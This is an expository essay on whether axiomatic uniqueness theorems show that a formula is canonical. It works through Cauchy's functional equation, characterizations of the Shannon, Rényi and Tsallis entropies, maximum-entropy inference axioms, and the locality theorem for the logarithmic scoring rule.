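# Axiomatic uniqueness theorems as evidence that a formalism is canonical

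## What a uniqueness theorem proves, and what it could be evidence for

An axiomatic uniqueness theorem proves that exactly one formula, or one narrow family of formulas, satisfies a stated list of conditions. Such theorems exist for many of the quantities used in probability, economics and physics. Shannon entropy, which measures the uncertainty in a probability distribution, has several. So do the laws of probability, expected utility (the probability-weighted average used to rank risky options), the logarithmic score for forecasts, and the Fisher metric, which gives distances between neighbouring probability distributions. The Shapley value and the Nash bargaining solution, two rules for dividing the gains from cooperation, also have them, as does the Born rule, which gives the probabilities of measurement outcomes in quantum mechanics.

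Writers often cite a uniqueness theorem as a reason to regard its formula as canonical, meaning that the concept itself determines the formula, rather than the taste or convenience of whoever formalizes it. Some arguments about artificial intelligence use the same inference to get from theorems about expected utility to the prediction that capable AI agents will behave as expected-utility maximizers. But proving that only one formula satisfies the conditions does not prove that it is the right formula, and the gap between these two claims varies a good deal from case to case.

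### Characterization, representation and uniqueness

The conditions on the list are called axioms, which here means only that a formula, rule or preference has to satisfy them. In *What's in an axiom?*, a study of the axioms that theorists use to compare voting rules, Endriss and Schmidtlein (2025) contrast this use of the word with the logician's. They describe a logician's axiom as obviously true and a voting theorist's as obviously desirable.

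A characterization theorem proves that exactly one object, or one family of objects, satisfies a given list of axioms. Leinster's *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) gives examples in which any measure with certain desirable properties must have a particular form. If no object satisfies all the axioms, the result is an impossibility theorem.

A representation theorem starts from preferences or beliefs. Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2019), in *What are axiomatizations good for?*, describe it as an equivalence between a decision rule that uses theoretical concepts, such as utility, and conditions on data that someone could in principle observe. In the simplest case, a person chooses from a finite set of options. Suppose the person can compare any two of them (completeness) and, whenever a is at least as good as b and b at least as good as c, also finds a at least as good as c (transitivity).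 Then some function u gives each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. One such function counts, for each option, how many options it is at least as good as. Conversely, anyone whose choices follow such a function satisfies both conditions.

The numbers in this example are far from unique. Scores of 1, 10 and 500 represent the ranking just as well as scores of 1, 2 and 3, so the function is unique only up to increasing transformations. Expected utility theorems also use preferences between lotteries, which makes the function unique up to what Gilboa and colleagues call positive affine transformations. This means that u can be replaced only by αu + β, with α positive. Temperature works the same way, since Celsius and Fahrenheit differ only in their unit and zero point. The claim that the step from c to b is twice the step from b to a therefore has a definite truth value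 under the expected utility theorem, but not under the ranking theorem.

Good lists also contain no passengers. By the definition in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Independence of an axiom system*, an axiom is independent of the others if some interpretation makes it false and all the others true. For a characterization theorem this means finding, for each axiom, a different formula that violates that axiom and satisfies the rest. (Expected utility theory has an axiom that is itself called independence, about mixing lotteries, which is a separate matter.)

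### A worked case: the logarithm

Suppose a population grows by a factor of x in one year and by a factor of y in the next, so that over two years it grows by xy. Someone wants a measure f of the amount of growth for which the yearly amounts add up:

f(xy) = f(x) + f(y) for all positive x and y.

If f is also continuous, so that a tiny change in the growth factor never makes the measure jump, then f(x) = c log x for some constant c.

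The proof is easiest after a change of variable that turns products into sums. Write g(u) = f(e^u) for every real number u. Since e^u times e^v is e^(u+v), the condition on f becomes

g(u + v) = g(u) + g(v).

This is Cauchy's functional equation, which Augustin-Louis Cauchy introduced in an 1821 book along with the equation for f and two other related equations (Reem, 2010, *Remarks on the Cauchy functional equation and variations of it*).

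Setting u = v = 0 gives g(0) = 2g(0), so g(0) = 0. Setting v = −u then gives g(−u) = −g(u), and adding u to itself n times gives g(nu) = n g(u). So g(n) = cn for every integer n, where c = g(1).

Adding n copies of a rational number m/n gives m, so n·g(m/n) = g(m) = cm. Hence g(m/n) = c(m/n).

That leaves the irrational numbers. Any real u is the limit of a sequence of rationals, such as longer and longer truncations of its decimal expansion. At each rational r in the sequence, g(r) = cr, so the values of g approach cu. Because g is continuous, they also approach g(u). So g(u) = cu for every real u, and undoing the change of variable gives f(x) = c log x.

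The constant c sets the unit. With the added axiom f(2) = 1, the only solution is the logarithm to base 2, which measures growth in doublings.

The proof needs only the equation to establish the formula for the rationals. It uses continuity once, to extend the formula to the irrationals, and without continuity the theorem fails. Georg Hamel showed this in 1905 using what is now called a Hamel basis, a set of real numbers such that every real number can be written in exactly one way as a finite sum of rational multiples of its members. We can choose any value for g at each basis member, and additivity then determines g everywhere else. Leinster's example sets g to 1 at one basis member b and to 0 at all the others, so g(u) is the coefficient of b in u. When two numbers are added, their coefficients of b add too, so g satisfies Cauchy's equation. But g is 1 at b and 0 at the other basis members,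 which are nonzero, so it cannot have the form cu. Its graph comes arbitrarily close to every point of the plane.

The two axioms are therefore independent, because Hamel's functions satisfy the equation but are not continuous, and f(x) = x is continuous but does not satisfy the equation.

The wild solutions should hardly trouble anyone who wants to measure growth, because conditions much weaker than continuity exclude them. Reem lists many such conditions, including that g is monotone or that it is bounded on some interval. Measurability, the minimal condition for the usual theory of integration to apply, is also enough, and Leinster remarks that every function for which anyone has written down an explicit formula is measurable. Hamel's construction needs the axiom of choice. By a theorem that Robert Solovay published in 1970, one can consistently do set theory without that axiom and assume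 that every real function is measurable, in which case the wild solutions do not exist. Authors usually call an axiom like continuity a regularity condition and present it as technical, which is fair here.

A condition that seems as harmless as continuity can exclude useful functions. Take the same equation, f(mn) = f(m) + f(n), on the positive integers only. As Leinster points out, one can now choose the value of f at each prime freely. One solution counts prime factors with repetition, so 8 has three, 9 has two, and 72 has five. This function is not a multiple of the logarithm, since its value is 2 at 4 but only 1 at 7. Paul Erdős proved that if f must also be increasing, the only solutions are f(n) = c log n, which rules out the prime-factor count that number theorists use routinely. To prove this, fix a number N with f(N) above zero (if there is none, f is zero everywhere and c = 0).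 For any n and any positive integer r, find the integer k for which n^r lies between N^k and N^(k+1). Because f is increasing and turns powers into multiples, f(n)/f(N) lies between k/r and (k+1)/r. The same reasoning puts log n/log N in the same interval. The interval has width 1/r, and r can be as large as one likes, so the two ratios are equal.

Proofs of many of the better-known uniqueness theorems use Cauchy's equation. Classical proofs for entropy use the version on the integers. In *All you need is log*, Balsubramani (2026) asks which measures of the difference between several probability distributions satisfy two requirements: processing the data never increases the measure, and the measure adds over independent repetitions. Repeating an experiment n times then multiplies the measure by n, which leads back to Cauchy's equation, and the processing requirement rules out the wild solutions.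 The remaining measures are built from logarithms. Without the additivity requirement, the f-divergences also qualify.

In quantum mechanics, the regularity condition does not even need to be assumed separately. Wright and Weigert (2019), in *Gleason-type Theorems from Cauchy's Functional Equation*, derive the Born rule by treating an assignment of probabilities to measurement outcomes as an additive function. Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, the function is bounded, which rules out wild (nonlinear) solutions. *Why qubits are exceptional in Gleason's theorem* (2026) also derives the rule, using a local version of the equation and the same bound.

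### Valid, apt, canonical

The theorem about growth is indisputable, but anyone who concludes from it that the logarithm is *the* measure of growth conflates three claims: that the theorem is valid, that its axioms express the concept of growth, and that the logarithm is therefore canonical. Only the first is mathematical. Endriss and Schmidtlein say explicitly that mathematical tools cannot settle which properties are reasonable axioms, and Leinster notes that which properties are desirable depends on one's perspective.

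Growth is a good test because most people measure it by percentages, x − 1, rather than logarithms. Growth of 100% one year and 200% the next multiplies a population by 2 and then by 3, which is total growth of 500%, not 300%. So percentages violate the additivity axiom, yet no one considers them a mistake. They satisfy a different equation, f(xy) = f(x) + x f(y), because the second year's growth applies to a larger population. Leinster solves a general equation that covers both measures, f(xy) = f(x) + w(x) f(y), where w can be any function. Apart from trivial ones, its measurable solutions are the multiples of the *q*-logarithms, a one-parameter family that includes both log x and x − 1. The everyday concept of growth doesn't seem to determine which member of the family to use. Additivity picks out log x, but whether to accept additivity depends on what the number will be used for.

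Even when the axioms of a representation theorem hold, the utility or probability it yields may not match the concept it is taken to represent. Gilboa and colleagues observe that people may consistently choose the better-paid job without becoming any happier. A utility function then describes their choices perfectly, but it would be premature to read it as a measure of well-being. They also recall the economist Robert Aumann's example of a man whose wife may die, and who would value everything else differently if she did. He may satisfy every axiom of Leonard Savage's theorem on subjective expected utility, which then yields a unique probability for her death, but that probability may differ from what he believes.

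A valid uniqueness theorem is also easy to produce, because every formula is the unique solution of some list of axioms. The crudest list restates the formula. For example, the cube is the only function that satisfies the axiom "f(x) = x³". This is formally legitimate. Endriss and Schmidtlein say that any property can serve as an axiom, and they quote the philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin's view that the formal line between axioms and solutions is arbitrary.

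A restatement this blunt fools nobody, but disguising it takes little effort. Require f to be continuous and, for all real x and y, to satisfy

f(∛(x³ + y³)) = f(x) + f(y).

The proof given above for the logarithm also works with cubes in place of logarithms, and the only solutions are the multiples of x³. The same method works for any continuous one-to-one function from the real numbers onto themselves. As a theorem about growth, the cube version would be absurd, since growth factors don't combine by taking the cube root of a sum of cubes. The axiom would be tailored, meaning that its main support is that it yields the formula its author already wanted. But the axiom is natural if x is the edge length of a cube of clay, because pressing cubes with edges x and y into a single cube gives an edge of ∛(x³ + y³). The amount of clay should add, and x³ is the right measure of it. The formal statement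 is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell the natural use from the absurd one.

As part of the point about arbitrariness, Mongin argues that a characterization is worth having because people can connect its axioms to principles that are hard to see in the formula. For example, someone with no opinion on logarithms may still have a firm opinion on whether yearly growth figures should add up to the total.

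### Four questions for each theorem

Additivity contributes most to the growth theorem's conclusion. Endriss and Schmidtlein propose a way to measure such contributions when the possibilities are finite. They define an axiom's strength as the share of all conceivable voting rules that it excludes, then divide the credit for a theorem among its axioms by a method modelled on the Shapley value. Their formula implies that with three voters and two candidates, only 81 of the 6,561 possible rules treat the candidates alike, so even this mild symmetry requirement excludes almost 99% of them. But counting can give an axiom too much credit. The wild solutions of Cauchy's equation vastly outnumber the linear ones, so a count would credit continuity with excluding nearly everything that additivity allows, even though no one was ever tempted by those solutions.

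One way to test an axiom is to drop or weaken it and see which other formulas become possible. If only pathological ones do, the axiom was a technicality. If usable alternatives appear, like the percentage or the count of prime factors, then adopting the axiom was a real choice, and the case for the formula is no stronger than the case for that axiom.

For growth, a rival list of axioms leads to a measure other than the logarithm. The list consists of the percentage equation, f(xy) = f(x) + x f(y), and the axiom f(2) = 1. Exchanging x and y leaves the left side unchanged, so f(x) + x f(y) = f(y) + y f(x). Setting y = 2 then gives f(x) = x − 1, with no need for continuity. Both uniqueness theorems are valid, but by the usual standards this one is better, because it has a shorter proof and fewer assumptions.

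The best support a formula can have from outside its axioms is an operational result, a theorem showing that the quantity answers a practical question, such as how far one can compress a file. Consider a population that alternates between gaining 50% one year and losing 50% the next. Its average percentage growth is zero, but it shrinks by a quarter every two years and is heading for extinction. The average of the natural logarithms of its yearly growth factors is about −0.14, and the negative sign correctly indicates long-run decline. The question of survival doesn't involve additivity, so this argument holds even if someone tailored the additivity axiom to produce the logarithm. But it supports the logarithm only for that question. A farmer who wants to know how much more feed to order next year still needs the percentage.

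## Shannon entropy and the families around it

Claude Shannon, the engineer who founded information theory, wanted a number for how uncertain someone is about an outcome when all they know is its probabilities p₁, …, pₙ. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), he asked for three properties of such a measure H:

1. H is continuous in the probabilities.
2. When n outcomes are equally likely, H increases with n.
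3. When a choice happens in two stages, H for the whole choice is H for the first stage plus the average H of the second stages, each weighted by the probability of reaching it.

The third axiom usually goes by the name of grouping. Shannon proved that the only functions with all three properties are

H = −K Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where K is a positive constant that sets the unit. With K = 1 and logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and a fair coin has an entropy of one bit.

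Shannon illustrates grouping with three outcomes that have probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. One can choose among them directly, or first toss a fair coin to decide between the first outcome and the other two, and then, if necessary, choose between those two with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. The direct calculation gives 0.500 + 0.528 + 0.431 = 1.459 bits. In two stages, the coin contributes 1 bit and the second choice contributes half of its 0.918 bits, because it arises only half the time, so the total is again 1.459 bits.

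### The proof

Let A(n) be the entropy of n equally likely outcomes. Picking one of mn outcomes is the same as picking one of m groups and then one of the n members of that group, so grouping gives A(mn) = A(m) + A(n). This is the logarithm equation on the positive integers. Since A is increasing, Shannon could use the squeeze between successive powers that proves Erdős's theorem to get A(n) = K log n.

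Now take unequal but rational probabilities, such as 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 again. Imagine six equally likely tickets, three marked a, two marked b and one marked c. Drawing a ticket has entropy K log 6. One can also learn the letter first and the particular ticket afterwards, so

K log 6 = H(1/2, 1/3, 1/6) + K(½ log 3 + ⅓ log 2 + ⅙ log 1).

In bits, H is therefore 2.585 − 1.126 = 1.459. In general, if pᵢ = nᵢ/N, the same reasoning gives K log N = H + K Σ pᵢ log nᵢ, so H = −K Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. Continuity then extends the formula to irrational probabilities.

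The proof depends mainly on grouping, which it uses for both equal and unequal probabilities. The weight is the most important part of grouping. Shannon weighted the second choice by 1/2 because it occurs half the time, which is a good reason for anyone interested in long-run averages.

### Weaker lists

Aleksandr Khinchin revised the list in 1953. In his version, as given by Jizba and Korbel (2019) in *When Shannon and Khinchin meet Shore and Johnson*, H is continuous, is largest when all outcomes are equally likely, and stays the same when an impossible outcome is added. Grouping becomes a rule for two variables that may depend on each other, H(A, B) = H(A) + H(B|A), where H(B|A) is the entropy of B given the value of A, averaged over A's values. Most later work on rival entropies starts from these four axioms.

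Dmitry Faddeev needed less in 1956. As Baez, Fritz and Leinster (2011) state the theorem in *A Characterization of Entropy in Terms of Information Loss*, H has to be continuous, must not depend on the order in which one lists the outcomes, and must satisfy grouping only for the splitting of one outcome into two. Without an axiom about growth, something else has to exclude the count of prime factors, which also satisfies A(mn) = A(m) + A(n). Separating one outcome from n + 1 equally likely ones gives

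A(n + 1) = H(1/(n+1), n/(n+1)) + (n/(n+1)) A(n).

For large n, the first term is close to the entropy of a certain outcome, which is zero. With some further work, one can show that A(n + 1) − A(n) tends to zero. The count of prime factors fails this condition (31 has one, 32 has five), and only multiples of the logarithm satisfy it. In *Axioms and uniqueness theorem of information entropies*, El Kaabouchi and Wang (2026) also drop the growth and maximum axioms, for a family of entropies that includes Shannon's.

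P. M. Lee showed in 1964 that the continuity assumption can be weakened to measurability, and G. Diderrich showed in 1975 that boundedness is enough, according to Csiszár's survey *Axiomatic Characterizations of Information Measures* (2008). Both proofs rely on the function f(x) = H(x, 1−x). For outcomes with probabilities x, y and 1 − x − y, the total entropy must be the same whether one first asks if the x outcome happened or if the y outcome did. Asking about x first gives f(x) + (1−x) f(y/(1−x)), so this expression must keep its value when x and y are swapped.

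János Aczél and Zoltán Daróczy found all the solutions that vanish at 0 and 1. They have the form f(x) = x h(x) + (1−x) h(1−x), where h is any function that turns products into sums. The only alternatives to Shannon's formula therefore come from the wild functions that Hamel's construction produces. Faddeev's continuity assumption excludes only these, so it is as harmless as it was for growth. Replacing continuity needs some care, because Daróczy and Gyula Maksa showed that requiring H to be nonnegative is not enough to single out Shannon's formula.

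Baez and colleagues moved the axioms from distributions to processes. Their axioms concern F, the amount of information lost by a deterministic process that merges outcomes, such as reporting only whether a fair die landed odd or even. They require that losses over successive stages add up, that choosing between two processes with a λ-biased coin loses the λ-weighted average of their losses, and that F is continuous. Then F must be a constant times the drop in Shannon entropy, which for the die is 2.585 − 1 = 1.585 bits. The proof defines the entropy of a distribution as the loss from merging all its outcomes into one, and shows that it satisfies Faddeev's conditions.

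The result is appealing because nothing in these axioms suggests p log p. But the second axiom is grouping in another form, since λ plays the role of the weight 1/2 in Shannon's example. Baez and colleagues also show that replacing λ with λ^α gives a different entropy, so anyone who doubts Shannon's weights should have the same doubts here.

Aczél, Bruno Forte and Che Tat Ng did without grouping in 1974. They required that entropy not depend on the order of the outcomes or on whether impossible ones are included, that the entropies of independent variables add (additivity), and that H(X, Y) never exceed H(X) + H(Y) (subadditivity). Csiszár considers this the most intuitively appealing of the axiomatic results. The solutions are the combinations αH + βH₀ with α and β nonnegative, where H₀ is the Hartley entropy, the logarithm of the number of possible outcomes. Getting Shannon entropy alone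 also requires continuity for two outcomes, which rules out the Hartley term. A coin that lands heads once in a billion tosses has a Hartley entropy of one bit, the same as a fair coin, but if heads becomes impossible the value drops to zero.

Engineers need the Hartley entropy when every message must have a codeword of the same length and no errors are acceptable. Continuity therefore excludes a useful measure on this list of axioms, whereas on Faddeev's it excluded only pathological functions. Whether a regularity condition is merely technical thus depends on the other axioms. Faddeev's grouping axiom already rules out the Hartley entropy, which for (1/2, 1/3, 1/6) is log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits, while the two-stage calculation gives 1 + ½ = 1.5 bits.

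Li, Chen and Asoodeh (2026), in *Lossless Source Coding with Marginal Distribution Constraint*, derive the same family from different conditions. They keep additivity, require that a function of X never has more entropy than X, and weaken subadditivity to the condition that H(X, Y) is at most twice the larger of H(X) and H(Y). Their proof uses a coding problem in which each code symbol must have exactly a prescribed distribution Q. For long runs of independent source symbols with distribution P, the number of code symbols needed per source symbol is the larger of H(P)/H(Q) and H₀(P)/H₀(Q). Any measure that meets the conditions must be consistent with this rate. Comparing P with collections of fair coins and coins with a nearly certain outcome then shows that the measure must have the form αH + βH₀.

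The same problem also gives continuity a practical meaning, since accepting it is much like agreeing to ignore events of negligible probability. If the decoder is allowed an arbitrarily small but nonzero probability of error, the Hartley ratio no longer matters and the rate becomes H(P)/H(Q).

### Rényi and Tsallis entropies

If an outcome of probability p carries −log p of information, then Shannon entropy is the average information. In 1961 Alfréd Rényi kept additivity but allowed other kinds of average, in which one transforms each value by a function ψ, averages the results and then transforms back. Additivity leaves only linear and exponential functions ψ, as Rényi conjectured and Daróczy proved. With ψ(x) = 2^((1−α)x), the information −log₂ p becomes p^(α−1), its average is Σ pᵢ^α, and transforming back gives

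H_α = log₂(Σ pᵢ^α) / (1 − α),

the Rényi entropy of order α. As α approaches 1 it becomes Shannon entropy. Order 0 gives the Hartley entropy, and very large orders approach the min-entropy, which depends only on the most likely outcome.

Another family comes from changing the weights in the grouping rule from pᵢ to pᵢ^q. For equally likely outcomes this gives f(mn) = f(n) + n^(1−q) f(m). As Suyari (2002) shows in *Generalization of Shannon-Khinchin Axioms to Nonextensive Systems and the Uniqueness Theorem*, exchanging m and n makes f(n) proportional to 1 − n^(1−q), by the same trick that picked out percentage growth. The ticket argument then leads to multiples of

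S_q = (1 − Σ pᵢ^q) / (q − 1).

Jan Havrda and František Charvát introduced this entropy in 1967, with a different constant that gives a fair coin the value 1. Physicists call it Tsallis entropy, after Constantino Tsallis, who proposed it for statistical mechanics in 1988.

The exchange trick needs no regularity condition. Jäckle and Keller (2017), in *Tsallis entropy and generalized Shannon additivity*, prove that for every positive q except 1 and 2, the modified grouping rule alone determines the formula up to a constant. At q = 2 one must add a mild condition such as symmetry, and at q = 1, which is Shannon's case, one must add boundedness. If one requires measurability throughout, *Cohomological Aspects of Entanglement Entropy* (2026) gives a single theorem for two outcomes, with Shannon entropy at order 1 and Tsallis entropy at every other order. Nearly every Tsallis entropy thus has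 a uniqueness theorem with fewer assumptions than Shannon's, which is a good reason not to judge such theorems by how many assumptions they make.

For most values of q, there is no obvious reason to weight a second stage by pᵢ^q, and the axiom looks tailored. The case q = 2 is an exception, because S₂ = 1 − Σ pᵢ² is the probability that two independent draws differ. Two draws differ if they fall into different groups, or if both fall into group i, which has probability pᵢ², and differ within it, so squared weights are correct for this quantity. Ecologists can use S₂ as the chance that two randomly chosen animals belong to different species, and Baez and colleagues note that G. P. Patil and Charles Taillie used this family to measure biological diversity in 1982.

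For the distribution (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), the sum of the squared probabilities is 3/8, and the measures compare as follows.

| Entropy | Value | Additive | Subadditive | Grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon | 1.5 bits | yes | yes | yes |
| Rényi, order 2 | log₂(8/3) = 1.415 bits | yes | no | no |
| Tsallis, order 2 | 5/8 = 0.625 | no | yes | only with squared weights |
| Hartley | log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits | yes | yes | no |

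Because Tsallis entropy isn't additive, two independent copies of this distribution have an entropy of 55/64, or about 0.86, instead of 1.25, the sum of their separate entropies. This isn't a defect, because the entropy here is a probability and can't exceed 1.

The Rényi entropy's loss is stranger and hard to accept in a measure of uncertainty, because a pair can have more entropy than its two parts added together, even when each part carries information about the other. Suppose two alarms each go off on 10% of days, but never on the same day. At order 2, each alarm has an entropy of 0.286 bits, which adds up to 0.573 for both, but the pair has 0.599.

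One can still give the Rényi entropy a grouping rule by redefining the average. *Foundations of entropy in complex systems* (2026) describes replacing the weights pᵢ with pᵢ^q/Σ pⱼ^q and using an exponential mean. If (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) is split first into two halves, the new weights at order 2 are still 1/2 and 1/2. The second-stage entropies are 0 and 1, and their exponential mean is −log₂(½ + ¼) = 0.415. Adding the first-stage entropy of 1 gives the required 1.415. The rule works, but it is hard to imagine anyone proposing this average without already having the Rényi entropy in mind. Jizba and Korbel put the word "judiciously" in quotation marks when they describe how people generalize the fourth axiom to obtain such entropies.

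Schlather and Ditscheid (2024), in *An Intrinsic Characterization of Shannon's and Rényi's Entropy*, characterize the Shannon, Rényi, min- and Hartley entropies by largely shared lists of conditions. The last condition on each list determines which entropy results.

### Axioms for inference

In 1957 the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed that someone who knows only certain facts about a distribution, such as its mean, should adopt the distribution that fits those facts and has the greatest Shannon entropy. If there is also a prior guess q, the rule is to choose the distribution p that fits those facts and minimizes the KL divergence Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ).

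John Shore and Rodney Johnson derived this rule in 1980 from axioms about inference instead of uncertainty. Balsubramani lists four axioms, which require that the answer be unique, that it not depend on the choice of coordinates, and that the method respect the independence of systems and of subsets. Shore and Johnson concluded that only maximizing Shannon entropy, or minimizing KL divergence when there is a prior guess, satisfies the axioms.

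Taken literally, that claim is too strong. As Jizba and Korbel note, any increasing function of an entropy reaches its maximum at the same distribution as the entropy itself. The Rényi and Tsallis entropies of order 2 both increase as Σ pᵢ² decreases, so maximizing either one always leads to the same inference. Axioms about inferences therefore cannot distinguish the two, and could at most fix the order.

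Jos Uffink objected in 1995 that the axioms do not determine a unique entropy. According to *Reformulation Invariance and the Axiomatic Foundations of Inference* (Trésor, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026), Uffink showed that they are equally compatible with the whole Rényi family.

Suppose someone knows only that each of two alarms goes off on 10% of days. Shannon entropy is greatest if the alarms are independent, so that both go off on 1% of days. The entropy of order 2 is greatest if they never go off on the same day. Inferring such a strong dependence from no evidence seems absurd, and one would expect the axiom about independent systems to rule it out.

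Whether the axiom excludes order 2 depends on its wording. *Learn your entropy from informative data* (Somazzi and Garlaschelli, 2025) states it for two independent systems, and requires that treating the information about them separately or jointly make no difference. But nobody has said that the alarms are independent. If they are stated to be, Σ pᵢ² for the pair is the product of the two separate sums, and order 2 gives the same answer either way. Excluding order 2 requires the stronger axiom that people with only separate information about two systems should infer that they are independent. That would be a sensible default for most purposes, but it is a view about what to conclude from ignorance, and consistency alone doesn't require it.

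Jizba and Korbel found that Khinchin's axioms yield the same wider class if entropies need not combine by addition. This class consists of all increasing functions of Rényi entropies. Physicists have continued to argue over whether to accept it. Trésor and colleagues recount that Steve Pressé and co-workers defended Shore and Johnson's axioms against Tsallis-type entropies in 2013, and that Tsallis replied in 2015 that the axioms are inadequate for wide classes of systems.

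Two recent papers narrow the class by adding an axiom, but they reach different results. Somazzi and Garlaschelli require that a uniform distribution carry no information about the order of the entropy. Four equally likely outcomes have a Rényi entropy of 2 bits at every order, but a Tsallis entropy of 0.75 at order 2 and about 0.47 at order 3, so only the Rényi family remains. The order then has to be estimated from data.

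Trésor and colleagues start from the principle that equivalent statements of a problem should get the same answer. For example, facts about the number of people on each floor of a building should lead to the same floor totals whether or not the description mentions rooms. This principle yields the f-divergences, Σ qᵢ f(pᵢ/qᵢ) with f convex. To reach KL divergence, they need two more requirements, each of which makes the method handle two kinds of information independently. They present these as further cases of the same principle, but someone can accept the principle for floors and rooms and still reject the last requirement, so uniqueness again depends on another choice.

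Csiszár's own axioms, published in 1991, show more clearly what each choice buys. Apart from regularity conditions, he required three things of an inference rule:

- Information about one set of outcomes does not affect the inference within the remaining outcomes (locality).
- Taking in weaker information first and stronger information afterwards leads to the same result as using the stronger information at once (transitivity).
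- If the only new information is the total probability of two outcomes, the rule divides that total in proportion to the prior guess (scaling).

Locality and regularity make the rule minimize a sum with one term for each outcome. Adding transitivity restricts the sum to the Bregman distances, which include squared distance, while adding scaling instead restricts it to the f-divergences. Only KL divergence belongs to both classes. A statistician who does not need transitivity can therefore consistently choose another f-divergence. If the unknown is a list of arbitrary real numbers instead of probabilities, similar axioms lead to least squares.

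### The coding theorem

Shannon attached little importance to the uniqueness theorem. He wrote that it was "in no way necessary for the present theory", that it lent his definitions some plausibility, and that their real justification would lie in their implications. He doesn't seem to have taken the name very seriously either. In *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy*, Landsman (2026) retells an anecdote in which John von Neumann recommended "entropy" to Shannon, partly because the function already had that name in thermodynamics, but chiefly because most people don't know what entropy really is, so Shannon would win every argument.

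The main implication is the source coding theorem. Suppose a source emits independent symbols with probabilities pᵢ. A message of N symbols, with N large, almost certainly contains about p₁N copies of the first symbol, p₂N of the second, and so on. Its probability is therefore roughly

p₁^(p₁N) · p₂^(p₂N) ⋯ = 2^(−NH).

These typical messages have a total probability close to 1, so there are about 2^(NH) of them, and numbering them takes about NH binary digits, or H per symbol. Shannon proved that no code can use fewer on average. This argument gets the formula by multiplying probabilities and counting messages, without assuming grouping.

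Shannon's example has four letters with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 use 1.75 digits per letter on average, which is exactly the entropy, while a code that ignores the probabilities needs 2. For probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, the best code for single symbols averages 1.5 digits, slightly more than the entropy of 1.459. But coding N symbols at a time brings the average to less than 1/N above the entropy, so blocks of 100 need fewer than 1.47 digits per symbol.

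The formula can be reached through large deviations as well as compression. Landsman builds the subject on large deviations, where entropies give the rate at which improbable averages become less probable as the sample grows. He regards Shannon entropy as a special case of KL divergence with a uniform prior.

Other entropies are useful for other practical problems. Csiszár lists several uses for Rényi entropies: coding when the penalty for a codeword grows exponentially with its length, random search, error bounds for communication channels, and privacy amplification, which cryptographers use to turn a partly secret key into a shorter, more secure one. The quadratic entropy 1 − Σ pᵢ² appears in coding for identification. These results justify the Rényi and Tsallis entropies where they apply, despite the awkward axioms, but they don't make either one an alternative to Shannon entropy for measuring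 how far a file can be compressed.

Csiszár, who contributed to both kinds of work, reviewed sixty years of axioms for entropy and found many good papers and many weak ones. He agreed with Shannon that theorems about a quantity's operational significance are what justify calling it an information measure. He knew of one case in which axioms had led to a new measure of practical interest, in Havrda and Charvát's paper, and one in which they had started research that later led to uses for a measure, in Rényi's. He also credited axiomatic work with proving that measures with certain desirable properties do not exist, but thought that its main results of the previous thirty years were of interest chiefly to specialists in functional equations. He thought better of the axioms for inference, because they concern what someone should do with incomplete information.

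Unlike most such characterizations, Li and colleagues' 2026 theorem on Shannon and Hartley entropy came from work on a coding problem. The characterization followed from their solution, and they call it a "slightly unexpected consequence".

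## The logarithmic score, KL divergence and cross-entropy training

A scoring rule grades a probability forecast once the outcome is known, with higher scores for better forecasts. The rule is proper if forecasters always maximize their expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score.

Suppose a forecaster gives tomorrow a 0.6 probability of being dry, 0.3 of being rainy and 0.1 of being snowy. Let q be the probability that the reported forecast gave to what actually happened. The logarithmic score is ln q. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is 1 minus the sum of the squared errors in the reported probabilities qⱼ, where the right answer is 1 for what happened and 0 for everything else. This simplifies to 2q − Σqⱼ². The linear score is q. The forecaster's expected scores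 for three possible reports are as follows.

| Report (dry, rain, snow) | Logarithmic | Brier | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 (honest) | −0.898 | 0.460 | 0.46 |
| 0.8, 0.15, 0.05 | −1.003 | 0.395 | 0.53 |
| 1, 0, 0 | −∞ | 0.200 | 0.60 |

Under the first two rules, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their true probabilities. Under the linear score, moving probability from snow to dry gains six times as much on average as it loses, so forecasters do best by reporting complete certainty.

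Proper scores correspond one-to-one with convex functions, apart from trivial differences. Given a smooth convex function G of a distribution, a forecaster who reports q is scored using the plane tangent to the graph of G at q. The score for outcome i is the plane's height at the distribution that makes i certain, so the expected score under p is the plane's height at p. Since G is convex, this height is at most G(p), with equality if q = p. The function Σpᵢ² generates the Brier score, and Σpᵢ ln pᵢ generates the logarithmic score. *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces* (Dawid, Lauritzen and Parry, 2011) traces the general result to John McCarthy, who stated it in 1956, and to Hendrickson and Buehler, who proved it in 1971.

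### The locality theorem

A score is local if, like the logarithmic score, it depends only on which outcome happened and the probability q that the forecast gave it. If tomorrow is dry, the forecasts (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), which both give dry weather a probability of 0.6, get the same logarithmic score. Their Brier scores are 0.74 and 0.76, because the Brier score also depends on the probabilities given to the other outcomes. With three or more outcomes, every local proper score has the form A ln q + B, where A is a nonnegative constant and B may depend on the outcome but not on the forecast.

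To see why, suppose that the score is f(q), and that f has a derivative. A forecaster with beliefs p₁, p₂, p₃ considers moving a tiny amount of probability from the second outcome to the first. At the honest report this can't bring a first-order gain or loss, so

p₁ f′(p₁) = p₂ f′(p₂).

The third outcome can have whatever probability is left, so this holds for any two positive numbers that add up to less than 1. For any x and y between 0 and 1, there is a positive z small enough that x + z and y + z are both below 1, so x f′(x) and y f′(y) both equal z f′(z). Therefore x f′(x) is a constant A, and f(x) = A ln x + B.

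Fischer proved the theorem in 1972 without assuming continuity or differentiability. Csiszár reports that János Aczél and Zoltán Daróczy's book credits this as the first fully general published proof. Unlike Shannon's entropy theorem, the theorem has no regularity condition for a critic to question.

With two outcomes, p₂ = 1 − p₁, so the equation only requires x f′(x) to be the same at x and 1 − x. Many functions satisfy this. The Brier score, for example, becomes 1 − 2(1 − q)², which is local because the probability of one outcome determines the probability of the other. Every score for a yes/no question is local for the same reason, so the theorem does not single out the logarithm there.

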